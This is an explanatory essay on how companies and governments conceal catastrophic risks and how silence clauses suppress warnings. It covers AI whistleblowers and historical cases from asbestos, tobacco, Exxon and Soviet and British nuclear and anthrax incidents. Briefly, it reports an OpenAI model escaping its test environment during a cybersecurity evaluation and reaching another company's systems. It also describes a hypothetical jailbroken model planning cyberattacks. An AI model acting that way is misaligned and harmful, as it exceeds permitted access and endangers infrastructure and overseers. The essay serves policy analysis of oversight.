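# How institutions conceal catastrophic risks, and how non-disclosure agreements suppress warnings

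## What counts as concealing a risk, and what a silence clause is

An organisation conceals a risk when it withholds information about a known danger from people who would act on it, or misstates the danger to them. The risk is catastrophic if it could cause mass death or comparable damage, though each statute sets its own threshold. Past cases involve asbestos, tobacco and nuclear accidents. Since 2024, cases have also involved frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) and the contracts their staff sign.

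In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI, where his job had been to forecast AI progress. The standard exit papers contained a promise not to criticise the company, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, the shares or units an employee has already earned. Kokotajlo refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts what he stood to lose at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo told The New York Times, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, that it was roughly $1.7 million and the vast majority of his net worth. After press coverage, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would drop the clause. The dispute was about whether a former employee could criticise the company, not about any false statement of a danger.

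### Four ways to keep a danger quiet

Lying is the easiest form of concealment to recognise. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that finds, in a routine internal test, that its new AI model will plan and carry out cyberattacks after some jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards). The attacks could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Because the company is under pressure to match its rivals, it adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, then misrepresents the test results in public.

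A company's silence about a risk is hard to judge, because companies have no general duty to publish everything they learn. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work, but have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They objected that companies could keep quiet without breaking any rule. Silence becomes concealment when the company knows of the danger and the people it leaves uninformed would have acted on the information.

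An organisation can also divide its work so that nobody knows enough to see the whole risk. One team runs the tests, another signs the customers, and the committee that should connect their work sees only what others send it. Kokotajlo alleged something similar. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models before release, and he said he had heard that in 2022 Microsoft tried out a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that it was running an unreleased OpenAI model. Microsoft denied the story, and its spokesman said the India tests used no OpenAI models. In a smaller example, a press account quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog said that many OpenAI employees who were not directly involved in launching ChatGPT, including some in safety functions, did not notice the launch. That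 may only mean the launch was low-key. Intent is harder to prove here than with the other three methods, since large organisations also divide knowledge for ordinary reasons.

Deterrence keeps people who do understand the risk from speaking by making the consequences too severe for them. It also makes the evidence harder for everyone else to interpret, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out when the letter appeared. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the newspaper report was about the Bing test. Readers outside the company couldn't tell whether he said so little because there was little to report or because the agreements that employees had signed forbade them to say more.

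An institution can use any of these methods to conceal a risk from the public, regulators, its board or its staff, and each group can respond to a warning differently. The public can stop buying, sue or vote. A regulator can order a test or halt a sale, if it has the power. Staff can fix the fault or refuse to work on it. A board can delay a release or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 over concerns about his candour, but he returned within days and the board's membership changed. A company may be frank with its regulator but say nothing to its own engineers, so anyone who accuses it of hiding a risk needs to specify from whom.

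### NDAs, non-disparagement clauses and releases

A silence clause is any contract term that restricts speech, whether by non-disclosure or by non-disparagement. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing specified information. An invented sentence of the type:

> The Employee shall not disclose to anyone outside the Company any unpublished information about its models, tests, research or plans.

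If this sentence is her only restriction, a former employee may call the company reckless in a newspaper as long as she relies on published facts, but she may not disclose an internal test result that would prove her right.

A non-disparagement clause closes off the criticism as well. Again invented:

> The Employee shall never make any statement, true or false, that could damage the reputation of the Company, its products or its officers.

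A true statement can still breach a clause like this. The law firm Ogletree Deakins warns employers that "disparaging" is considerably broader than "defamatory", and that many courts have found truthful statements disparaging. OpenAI's exit papers combined both kinds of ban, and on Bullock and Arnold's reading they would have stopped former staff from ever criticising the company, even on the basis of publicly known facts.

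Non-disparagement clauses are common. One person interviewed for Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023) had never seen a release agreement without one, so such a clause is not evidence that an employer is hiding a danger.

The release in "release agreement" is a third kind of term. A general release gives up legal claims:

> In return for the Severance Payment, the Employee gives up every claim against the Company that exists on the date of signature, including claims the Employee does not know about.

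A release restricts lawsuits rather than speech, so strictly it is not a silence clause. It matters here because, according to Fortune, the typical separation agreement contains both a liability release and a non-disparagement clause, and the employee must sign to receive severance. An employee who signs may lose the chance to sue over retaliation, meaning dismissal or other harm an employer does to someone for making a report. A lawsuit is also one of the few ways to bring internal documents before a court. In an ordinary American layoff, the employer pays for these promises with money it often does not otherwise owe. OpenAI's papers instead put at risk equity that the employee had already earned, so comparing them to routine severance is a weak defence.

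Some contracts soften all this with a carve-out, wording that exempts certain speech from a silence clause:

> Nothing in this Agreement prevents the Employee from reporting a breach of law, or a danger to public health or safety, to a government agency.

US federal agencies may not enforce an NDA against their own staff unless it includes a statement that it does not override employees' whistleblower rights. Section 2302 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code prescribes the wording, which Congress added in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). In the UK, the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* voids any term in a worker's agreement with an employer to the extent that it purports to prevent a protected disclosure, which is a report for which the law forbids punishing the worker.

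An explicit exemption for protected disclosures is useful even when the law already voids a term that would prevent them, because employees read their contracts more often than statutes. In autumn 2026, some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain protested against a lifetime non-disparagement clause that, according to a colleague who had resigned, lacked any such exemption. One employee, cited by IBTimes UK in *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, doubted that the clause was enforceable but feared that it would silence colleagues anyway. Bullock and Arnold likewise argue that, with American NDAs, the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a whistleblower even if the company would eventually lose.

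### When secrecy is legitimate

Organisations have good reasons to keep a lot of information secret. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it secret, so a company that could not hold its staff to confidentiality would soon have no trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, accept that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors without penalty. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also asks for freedom to raise concerns only "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected", and accepts that concerns should first go through an anonymous internal and regulatory process once one exists.

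Governments have military and diplomatic secrets to guard. Personal data is another reason for secrecy, since an honest incident report may contain a user's private messages or a patient's records. Some information is useful mainly to attackers, such as the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards or the location of an unrepaired flaw in a server.

All these grounds are open to abuse. We can tell a reason from an excuse by asking who is denied the information and whether they could have acted on it. If the company with the jailbroken model leaves the prompts out of its public report, it keeps a tool from criminals, and readers lose nothing they could have used to protect themselves. If it also leaves out the fact that the safeguards fail, hospitals and power companies that might have prepared for an attack do not prepare. If it withholds the prompts even from the agency responsible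 for cyber defence, security no longer explains the silence, because the agency could have used them for defence and posed no threat itself.

American law generally lets federal employees give warnings that contain classified information, but limits who may receive them. An employee who gives a newspaper information that an executive order keeps secret for national defence has no protection under section 2302. But she may take the same information to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal whistleblowers. She may also take it to Congress if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods.

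The test is hard to apply in some cases. Reporting a danger six months late does the same damage as concealment if somebody could have acted in that time, even if the company had an innocent reason for the delay, such as checking the result. That no regulator had the power to act is a poor defence, since legislators learn from warnings which powers are missing, and in AI, as Bullock and Arnold observe, the people who built a model are often the only ones able to identify its risks. Concealment also requires knowledge, so a developer that never tested for a danger may be negligent but has nothing to withhold. The claim that a company knew is an allegation until documents, testimony or a court confirm it.

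### Breaking the law and endangering people lawfully

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The scholarly definition quoted in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices". Legal protection is narrower, so a person can meet this definition and still be unprotected. US statutes generally require the report to fit an identified category of misconduct, and some protect it only if it goes to particular recipients, according to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*.

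The most consequential gap is that many statutes protect people who report a breach of law but not people who warn of a lawful danger. An engineer may be protected if she says her employer is ignoring the safety code, but not if she warns that people may die even though the employer follows every rule.

A British Act of 1998 covers both engineers. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that the information tends to show a failure to comply with a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, or deliberate concealment of either. Parliament later amended this protection, which is now in the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, to require that the worker also reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. Congress similarly allows US federal employees to report a violation of law or, as a separate ground, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".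 They do not have to be right, as long as a disinterested observer with the same facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion.

Private employees in the United States have no general equivalent. Federal law protects railroad workers who report hazardous conditions, but most federal protections in the private sector cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues find that most state laws protect only reports of illegality, with New York an exception. This leaves a gap for new technology, which lawmakers are slow to regulate. Bullock and Arnold think an enterprising prosecutor might successfully charge the company in their hypothetical after a disaster, but that before one it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law. An employee who told an agency in confidence might therefore have no recourse if the company dismissed her. Sayidali and colleagues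 discuss a real event from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

Extending the "substantial and specific danger" standard to such employees would help, but how much depends on what the standard requires. The leading explanation comes from *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, was removed from her job after she told a Washington Post reporter and a congressional staffer what a tight budget meant for her force. A federal appeals court ruled that the board reviewing her case had wrongly treated her warnings purely as a policy disagreement. It told the board to consider how likely, how soon and how serious the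 harm was. The judges cited a 1978 Senate report, which said that a nuclear engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate would be protected, but an environmental official who complains that his agency does too little would not. They also upheld misconduct charges against Chambers, including one for revealing security information she should have known was sensitive, which shows that a single interview can contain both a possible warning and a breach of confidence.

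Opinions differ on whether the law would protect warnings about AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says protecting them would be difficult, because the nature and timing of the risks are hard to determine in advance and experts disagree about them. It cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues are more confident, noting that courts have not required a catastrophe to happen before an employee may speak. Bullock and Arnold think that fears of highly speculative future harm would probably not be protected, and the factors in *Chambers* support their view. A repeatable test in which a model plans attacks is similar to the example of the engineer's cooling system. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity is closer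 to the official's general complaint. An employee with only such a forecast would have to rely on not having signed a silence clause.

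## Companies that measured a danger and denied it: asbestos, tobacco and oil, 1930s to 1990s

Most claims that a company knew of a danger remain allegations. Asbestos, tobacco and oil are exceptions because lawsuits and leaks put many internal papers into public archives, where anyone can compare what a company's staff wrote with what the company told outsiders.

### Asbestos

James Fischer bagged asbestos fibre and ground ore at a New Jersey plant from 1938 to 1942 and again in 1945. Neither his employer nor the asbestos suppliers warned him of the danger. His lungs began to fail in 1977. A jury awarded him and his wife $91,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, most of it against Johns-Manville, the country's biggest asbestos company. In *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (Clifford, 1986), the Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the award. For compensation, the law presumed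 that a supplier knew of its product's dangers, but punitive damages required proof of deliberate wrongdoing, so the case depended on what Johns-Manville had known when Fischer was exposed.

The company admitted that by the early 1930s it knew of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, among workers who had breathed high levels of almost pure fibre for years. It also admitted knowing in the early 1940s that asbestos was dangerous to industrial workers exposed to too much of it. The company belonged to a research foundation that sent members a monthly digest of medical articles. Between 1936 and 1941, the digests covered eleven articles on the lung hazard and ways to protect workers.

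Workers were already making claims by 1933. In November of that year, the executive committee of Johns-Manville's board authorised the president to settle such cases on whatever terms he thought best. One notorious settlement from 1933 also bound the workers' lawyer. According to *The Less Said About Asbestos, the Better*, an episode of the podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, Anna Pirskowski and ten other workers, whose litigation began in 1929, shared $30,000, or about $2,727 each, and their attorney accepted a permanent ban from asbestos litigation. The podcast features lawyers who bring asbestos claims, and it may overstate the ban. In the wording usually attributed to the company's board minutes, the lawyer promised only not to take part, directly or indirectly, in new actions against the corporation. Clifford's opinion covers the November resolution but not this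 promise.

Under either wording, the lawyer's promise helped the company more than a worker's silence could have. A worker who takes money and keeps quiet removes one claim, but this lawyer had learned which doctors would testify and how the company defended itself, and the next sick worker had to start again with a lawyer who knew neither. The people who lost most from the agreement had not signed it and probably never heard of it. American rules of professional conduct now forbid lawyers to make such promises.

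In December 1933 senior Johns-Manville staff met officials of Raybestos-Manhattan, another large supplier, to discuss how the industry might reduce the risk to employees. According to the minutes, they agreed to continue, for now, their "past policy of keeping this matter confidential". As far as the court could tell, Johns-Manville never arranged or attended an industry-wide meeting on the subject.

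The court considered the correspondence of Sumner Simpson, Raybestos-Manhattan's president, the most damaging evidence. Simpson had asked the trade magazine *Asbestos* not to publish articles on asbestosis. In October 1935 its editor, a Miss Rossiter, suggested that it might be time for a positive piece about the industry's precautions, to counter bad publicity in the newspapers. Simpson forwarded her letter to Vandiver Brown, the secretary of Johns-Manville, with the comment that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that asbestosis should receive "the minimum of publicity". If an article did appear, he wanted the editors to use American rather than English data, because a Dr Lanza had often told him that American cases were milder. In 1941 Brown wrote to Simpson about a book that apparently linked asbestos to lung disease. He said he had been in touch with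 Rossiter and was inclined to think she would leave out her planned review.

Doctors could learn about asbestosis despite a magazine editor's silence. The eleven articles in the digests came from scientific journals, and Britain had regulated asbestos dust in factories since 1931. Johns-Manville could therefore argue that it had kept no medical secret, but it withheld the danger from the people who handled its product. Fischer, who could have worn a mask or found other work had he known, did not read medical journals. A warning on the sacks would have reached him and the others who handled them.

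The industry had more control over research it paid for. Anthony Lanza, the doctor Brown cited, worked for the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company and studied asbestos workers for a US public health report. *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making* recounts that Johns-Manville's lawyers asked him to delete a sentence warning that asbestosis could kill even without complications, and that he deleted it. If that is true, Brown's own company helped create the mild American picture that he wanted editors to use.

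In November 1936 nine asbestos companies, including Johns-Manville and Raybestos-Manhattan, agreed to pay the Saranac Laboratory in New York State about $5,000 a year for experiments on animals. *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making* quotes contract terms that gave the companies ownership of the results and allowed publication only "if deemed desirable". By February 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, had found lung tumours in eight of eleven mice that had inhaled asbestos dust. Gardner himself told Brown that the cancer finding would be better left out of the report. He may have had a scientific reason, since the sample was small and some of the unexposed mice also had tumours. A cautious scientist would normally repeat such an experiment and publish the result either way, but Gardner's contract left publication to the companies. He died in 1946, and the version of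 the work published in 1951 omitted the tumours.

Scholars put much of the blame for these events on insurers as well as manufacturers. Lilienfeld (1991) concluded in *The silence* that the asbestos industry and many of its insurers systematically developed evidence that asbestos causes cancer and then suppressed it, and that hundreds of thousands of people died as a result. Egilman, Bird and Lee (2014) found in *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* that the public learned of the hazards of asbestos and silica dust several decades after the industry did, and they attributed much of the delay to Metropolitan Life and the asbestos companies.

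The most quoted evidence about motive is weaker than the letters because it is one man's memory of a conversation decades earlier. The law firm Baron & Budd, which represents asbestos victims, reproduces testimony by Charles Roemer, formerly of the asbestos company Unarco, about a meeting in the early 1940s. Roemer recalled that one of the two Brown brothers who ran Johns-Manville called Unarco's managers fools for telling employees that they had asbestosis. Roemer asked Brown whether he would let such men work until they dropped dead, and Brown replied, "Yes. We save a lot of money that way." The testimony does suggest that telling sick workers was practical at the time, since Unarco was apparently doing it.

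The silence lasted partly because asbestos harms people slowly. In *Coping with Insidious Injuries*, Calhoun and Hiller use Johns-Manville as their case of an injury whose cause is hard to see because it appears after a long delay, in only some of those exposed, and often as a disease that has other causes. Fischer fell ill more than thirty years after he left the plant, and his doctor attributed part of his disability to smoking. Simpson had meanwhile kept his papers. *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making* describes about 6,000 documents filed under "DUST" in an executive safe. They came out through litigation in the 1970s, long after the men who wrote the letters had left their posts.

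### Tobacco and Jeffrey Wigand

Cigarette makers could not hide the danger as easily, because university scientists had already linked smoking to lung cancer in widely reported studies, so the companies disputed the evidence. In January 1954 most of the large American manufacturers placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health and promised to fund research into the question.

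Tobacco companies' own staff expressed less doubt about the dangers of smoking than the companies did in public. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memorandum that nicotine is addictive and the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. A 1969 Brown & Williamson marketing paper described doubt as the company's product because it was the best way to compete with what the public had come to accept as fact.

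In April 1994, thirty-one years after Yeaman's memorandum, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified before a committee of the US House of Representatives. Each said under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive. One of them was Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson.

Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's vice-president for research and development from 1989 until the company dismissed him in March 1993. His severance agreement required him to keep its information confidential. Later that year the company accused him of breaking the agreement by discussing his severance terms with a colleague. It sued him and put his severance benefits in doubt, including his family's health insurance. One of his daughters needed expensive medical care, and Wigand could keep the insurance only by signing a stricter confidentiality agreement that bound him for life. He signed it.

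In August 1995 he nevertheless recorded an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*. The network's lawyers warned that Brown & Williamson might sue CBS for tortious interference, which means knowingly inducing someone to break a contract with a third party. Proving that a report is true defends a broadcaster against a libel claim, but it gives much less protection against an interference claim, because the complaint is about the broken contract. The damages could have been very large. On 12 November 1995 CBS broadcast the programme without the interview.

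It is unclear whether the legal danger was real. Brown & Williamson never sued CBS, so no court ruled on the theory, and many media lawyers doubted it would succeed against a news report on public health. Critics pointed to other motives. Westinghouse was about to buy CBS, and a huge lawsuit might have disrupted the sale. Laurence Tisch, CBS's chairman, also led the company that owned Lorillard, another cigarette maker. Even so, Wigand's agreement with his former employer changed what CBS was willing to show, although CBS was not a party to it.

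Wigand's evidence came out when Mississippi, which was suing the tobacco companies to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, called him as a witness. Private parties can agree to keep information confidential, but they have much less power to prevent a court from compelling testimony. Brown & Williamson tried to stop Wigand by suing him in Kentucky, where he lived. It obtained an order against further disclosures, so he risked punishment for contempt when he returned home after testifying. He testified in Mississippi on 29 November 1995. He said that Sandefur had privately acknowledged that nicotine was addictive, that company lawyers had altered the minutes of a scientific meeting, and that the company had kept a flavouring he considered unsafe in its pipe tobacco.

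Brown & Williamson rejected his account and compiled a long dossier attacking his character. *The Wall Street Journal* published the substance of his sealed testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February. In 1997 Brown & Williamson dropped its lawsuit against him as part of a wider settlement with the states.

The agreement had delayed the interview by about six months, and much of what Wigand knew was already public by then. Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had worked on Brown & Williamson's files, had secretly copied thousands of pages, and researchers at the University of California published analyses of them in July 1995. Wigand could add to the documents by explaining what his colleagues had meant, and lawyers could cross-examine him. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a case brought by the US government that the major cigarette companies had knowingly deceived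 the public about addiction and the health effects of smoking. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. The law on agreements like Wigand's changed only gradually, partly through later limits on what an employer may forbid.

### How researchers scored Exxon's climate projections

Unlike the asbestos companies, Exxon had scientists who published some of their best work. In 2015 journalists uncovered internal papers showing that these scientists had warned executives since at least 1977 that burning fossil fuels could heat the planet. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, measured how accurate the company's knowledge was.

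Supran and colleagues gathered 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists. They kept the twelve that contained both a forecast of temperature over time and the future carbon dioxide level it assumed. These were seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003, with sixteen projections between them. Company scientists had built or run the models behind twelve of the projections, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research. The researchers converted the printed graphs into numbers. They then fitted a straight line to each forecast from its publication date to 2019, or to its end if that came sooner, and did the same for thermometer records.

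A projection passed their first test if the difference between the two slopes was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ten of the sixteen passed. The test has a weakness, though, because a scientist can understand the climate perfectly and still guess wrongly how much coal and oil people will burn. A second version therefore compared the warming with the change in radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap:

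> response to doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (temperature change ÷ change in forcing)

Here 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, the researchers calculated the change in forcing as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later level to the starting level. Twelve of the sixteen projections passed this version of the test.

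The headline result, that 63 to 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, comes from these counts. The lower figure is ten passes out of sixteen. The higher figure counts each graph or table once, instead of counting its high, middle and low scenarios separately. That gives ten passes out of twelve on the first test. The percentages are the share of forecasts that passed and don't measure how close each one came. A forecast passes more easily if it has wide error bars.

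Closeness required a separate measure, the skill score, which compares a forecast's error with the error of assuming that the temperature would not change at all:

> skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of assuming no change)

A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and a forecast no more accurate than assuming no change scores zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for eighteen academic and government projections that other researchers had scored. The three scenarios of James Hansen, the NASA scientist who warned Congress in 1988, scored between 38 and 66 per cent. An Exxon graph from 1982 scored 82 per cent but narrowly failed the consistency test. The company's earliest projection, from 1977, predicted too much warming and was less accurate than assuming no warming at all.

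The projections in the company's documents averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, plus or minus 0.04°C. The independent projections averaged 0.19°C. Two of the eighteen independent projections were also among Exxon's sixteen, but leaving them out made almost no difference.

The comparison with public statements needs less mathematics. These are the main contrasts that Supran and colleagues drew:

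| Question | Company scientists' findings | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Was the Earth about to cool? | In 1977 James Black showed Exxon's management committee a graph of a "super-interglacial", hotter than any period in at least 150,000 years | In 2001 an ExxonMobil press release recalled that people in the 1970s had worried about global cooling |
| When could scientists detect human-caused warming? | Eleven documents from 1979 to 1985 pointed to about 2000, give or take five years | In 2004 ExxonMobil stated that uncertainty still limited any objective measure of the human role |
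| Could models separate 450 from 600 parts per million of CO₂? | Exxon's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C | In 2015 chief executive Rex Tillerson said "the models simply are not that good" |
| How much carbon could people still burn? | Five studies from 1982 to 2005 gave a range for limiting warming to about 2°C, in line with current estimates | Supran and colleagues knew of no warning to investors, customers or the public |

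The 1982 projection came from an internal briefing that circulated widely among Exxon's managers and was labeled "proprietary information for authorized company use only", so it is stronger evidence than a scientist's private calculation would be. The carbon-budget comparison is weaker evidence, because the company published at least some of those studies and had no obligation to point investors to them.

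### ExxonMobil's objections

Supran and Oreskes had first compared the text of internal documents, scientific papers and "advertorials" (paid columns in *The New York Times* that looked like opinion pieces) in 2017. Around four-fifths of the internal documents and of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, and 81 per cent expressed doubt.

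ExxonMobil objected that the researchers had combined Exxon and Mobil, which merged only in 1999. Most of the internal papers came from Exxon, whereas Mobil had paid for the earlier advertorials, so the company argued that the comparison did not show one company contradicting itself. It also complained that the advertorials were not a fair sample because an environmental group had collected them. Supran and Oreskes answered in 2020 with a much larger set of advertorials and with evidence that Mobil had done its own climate research and that Exxon had also promoted doubt before the merger.

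The objection about separate companies is sound in principle, because one company's knowledge doesn't make another company's advertisement dishonest. It is weaker against the 2023 paper, because most of the public statements that Supran and colleagues quote date from after the merger, when the combined company had Exxon's research. They also understate one earlier example by listing Lee Raymond as Mobil's chief executive in 1997, when he questioned whether the Earth was really warming and recalled 1970s predictions of an ice age. He ran Exxon, whose own scientist had presented the opposite forecast to its management committee twenty years before.

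When the 2023 paper appeared, an ExxonMobil spokesman said that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. He disputed the interpretation of the projections but not their scores. Supran, however, went further than his results allowed. In a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), he called the paper the "nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's claims that it had been falsely accused. He and Oreskes have also given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares, as the paper discloses. Readers may reasonably discount how they describe their findings, but anyone with the documents can repeat the calculations.

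### What the comparison can prove about intent

The comparison can prove that a company knew something by a certain date, and can show that a later public statement contradicted the company's own findings. When a document reached senior managers, as Black's graph and the 1982 briefing did, the comparison can also show that the knowledge had spread beyond the laboratory.

The uncertainty that Exxon's scientists reported to management is better evidence of concealment than the accuracy of their forecasts, which matters less than headlines about Exxon suggest. The scientists' margin of error was about 21 per cent, close to the 16 per cent of independent researchers, and it excluded the possibility that human activity would cause no warming. ExxonMobil was still telling the public in the early 2010s that science could not separate human from natural causes. Nobody in 1982 knew how warm 2019 would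 be, so the forecasts' accuracy does not show how confident Exxon's managers were at the time. A company that suppressed a warning which later turned out wrong would still have concealed what it believed.

Even so, a contradiction between a memo and a speech can have several explanations. The speaker may never have seen the memo, or may have read it but trusted other scientists more. People in large companies disagree, and the papers that reach an archive may not represent what most managers thought. Supran and colleagues used every relevant internal document they knew to be public, but they could not include those ExxonMobil keeps private.

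Evidence of intent has to come from people discussing what outsiders should be told. Simpson and Brown did this in their 1935 letters, so the New Jersey courts found the letters more persuasive than the medical digests would have been alone. The tobacco paper about selling doubt is the same kind of evidence. For Exxon, the nearest equivalent is a 1988 internal memo that proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science of the greenhouse effect. It is less conclusive than the asbestos letters because the science in 1988 did contain real uncertainty, and a company may lawfully stress it. Doing so becomes hard to defend once the company's own scientists have largely resolved the uncertainties it stresses.

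New York's attorney general took ExxonMobil to trial, accusing it of misleading investors about how it accounted for the costs of future climate rules, and lost in 2019. The judge wrote that he was deciding a securities case and was not absolving the company of responsibility for climate change. Massachusetts and dozens of other states, cities and counties have brought claims closer to what Supran and colleagues studied. Exxon's knowledge and its contradictory statements are well documented, but unlike the tobacco companies, it has not been found by a court to have set out to deceive.

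Outsiders could not make these comparisons at the time, when they would have been most useful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) draws on the history of consumer products and energy to argue that regulators should use an industry's expertise but have independent means of checking its safety claims. In 1982, an independent reviewer could have compared Exxon's briefing with its public position and asked the people responsible for both, who still worked there, why the two differed.

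## Governments and agencies that hid accidents, 1957 to 1992

A government that runs a dangerous plant has more power to suppress information than a company like Johns-Manville, which needed a friendly editor to keep asbestosis out of a trade magazine. The government can classify the accident report and prosecute anyone who leaks it. The Soviet government also controlled the newspapers.

### Kyshtym and Windscale

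On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste whose cooling had failed exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. Historians call it the Kyshtym explosion, after a nearby town, because Mayak's own town did not appear on maps. Fallout settled along a strip about 300 kilometres long. Over the next two years the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out, mostly without telling them why. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the explosion in *New Scientist* in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority called the story rubbish. The Soviet government confirmed the explosion in 1989. American and British plants stored similar waste in tanks, so their engineers could have used the information.

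Eleven days after the explosion, staff at Windscale in north-west England found fuel burning in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. The government admitted the fire and within days banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland, so local people could protect themselves. But it withheld much of the explanation. Sir William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, completed an inquiry that month. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, was trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared that Penney's account of poor instruments and organisation would discourage the Americans. He published an edited version in November 1957. The full report stayed closed until January 1988, under the thirty-year secrecy rule then in force for government papers. Some of its technical detail might have helped a foreign weapons programme, but fear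 of embarrassment in Washington did not justify withholding the rest from Parliament.

### Sverdlovsk and the wind records

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet journals reported in 1980 that the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. If the Americans were right, the laboratory's work might have violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

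The meat story was believable because the region's livestock had suffered from anthrax since before 1917. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented it in the United States with detailed figures. They reported 79 intestinal cases, 64 of them fatal, and 17 skin infections, none of them fatal. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who attended, thought the account was plausible but wanted more evidence. He had been asking for years to take independent scientists to the city, and got there in June 1992.

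By then the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructed the cases with the help of a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families. The researchers checked the list against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and friends to learn where each victim had spent the working day.

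Of the 66 patients investigators could map, 60 had worked or lived in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients from outside the zone helped establish the date of exposure. They were army reservists who had attended daytime classes at a base next to the laboratory, starting on Monday 2 April. Archived readings from the city's airport showed a northerly wind blowing along the zone for most of that day, but fewer than 2 per cent of readings from the rest of April showed such a wind. Sheep and cattle had also died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. If meat had spread the disease through shops and kitchens, the cases would not be expected to follow the wind. Russian pathologists who had done autopsies during the outbreak had meanwhile published evidence that the dead had inhaled the spores.

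A Russian official objected that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the laboratory. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it drifts. They calculated that between 300 metres and three kilometres, the dose at its centre fell by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width fell by only a factor of four. They could not explain why nobody under 24 had caught the inhaled disease, or what had caused the release. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. He worked for a different organisation from the military laboratory, so his account may be second-hand.

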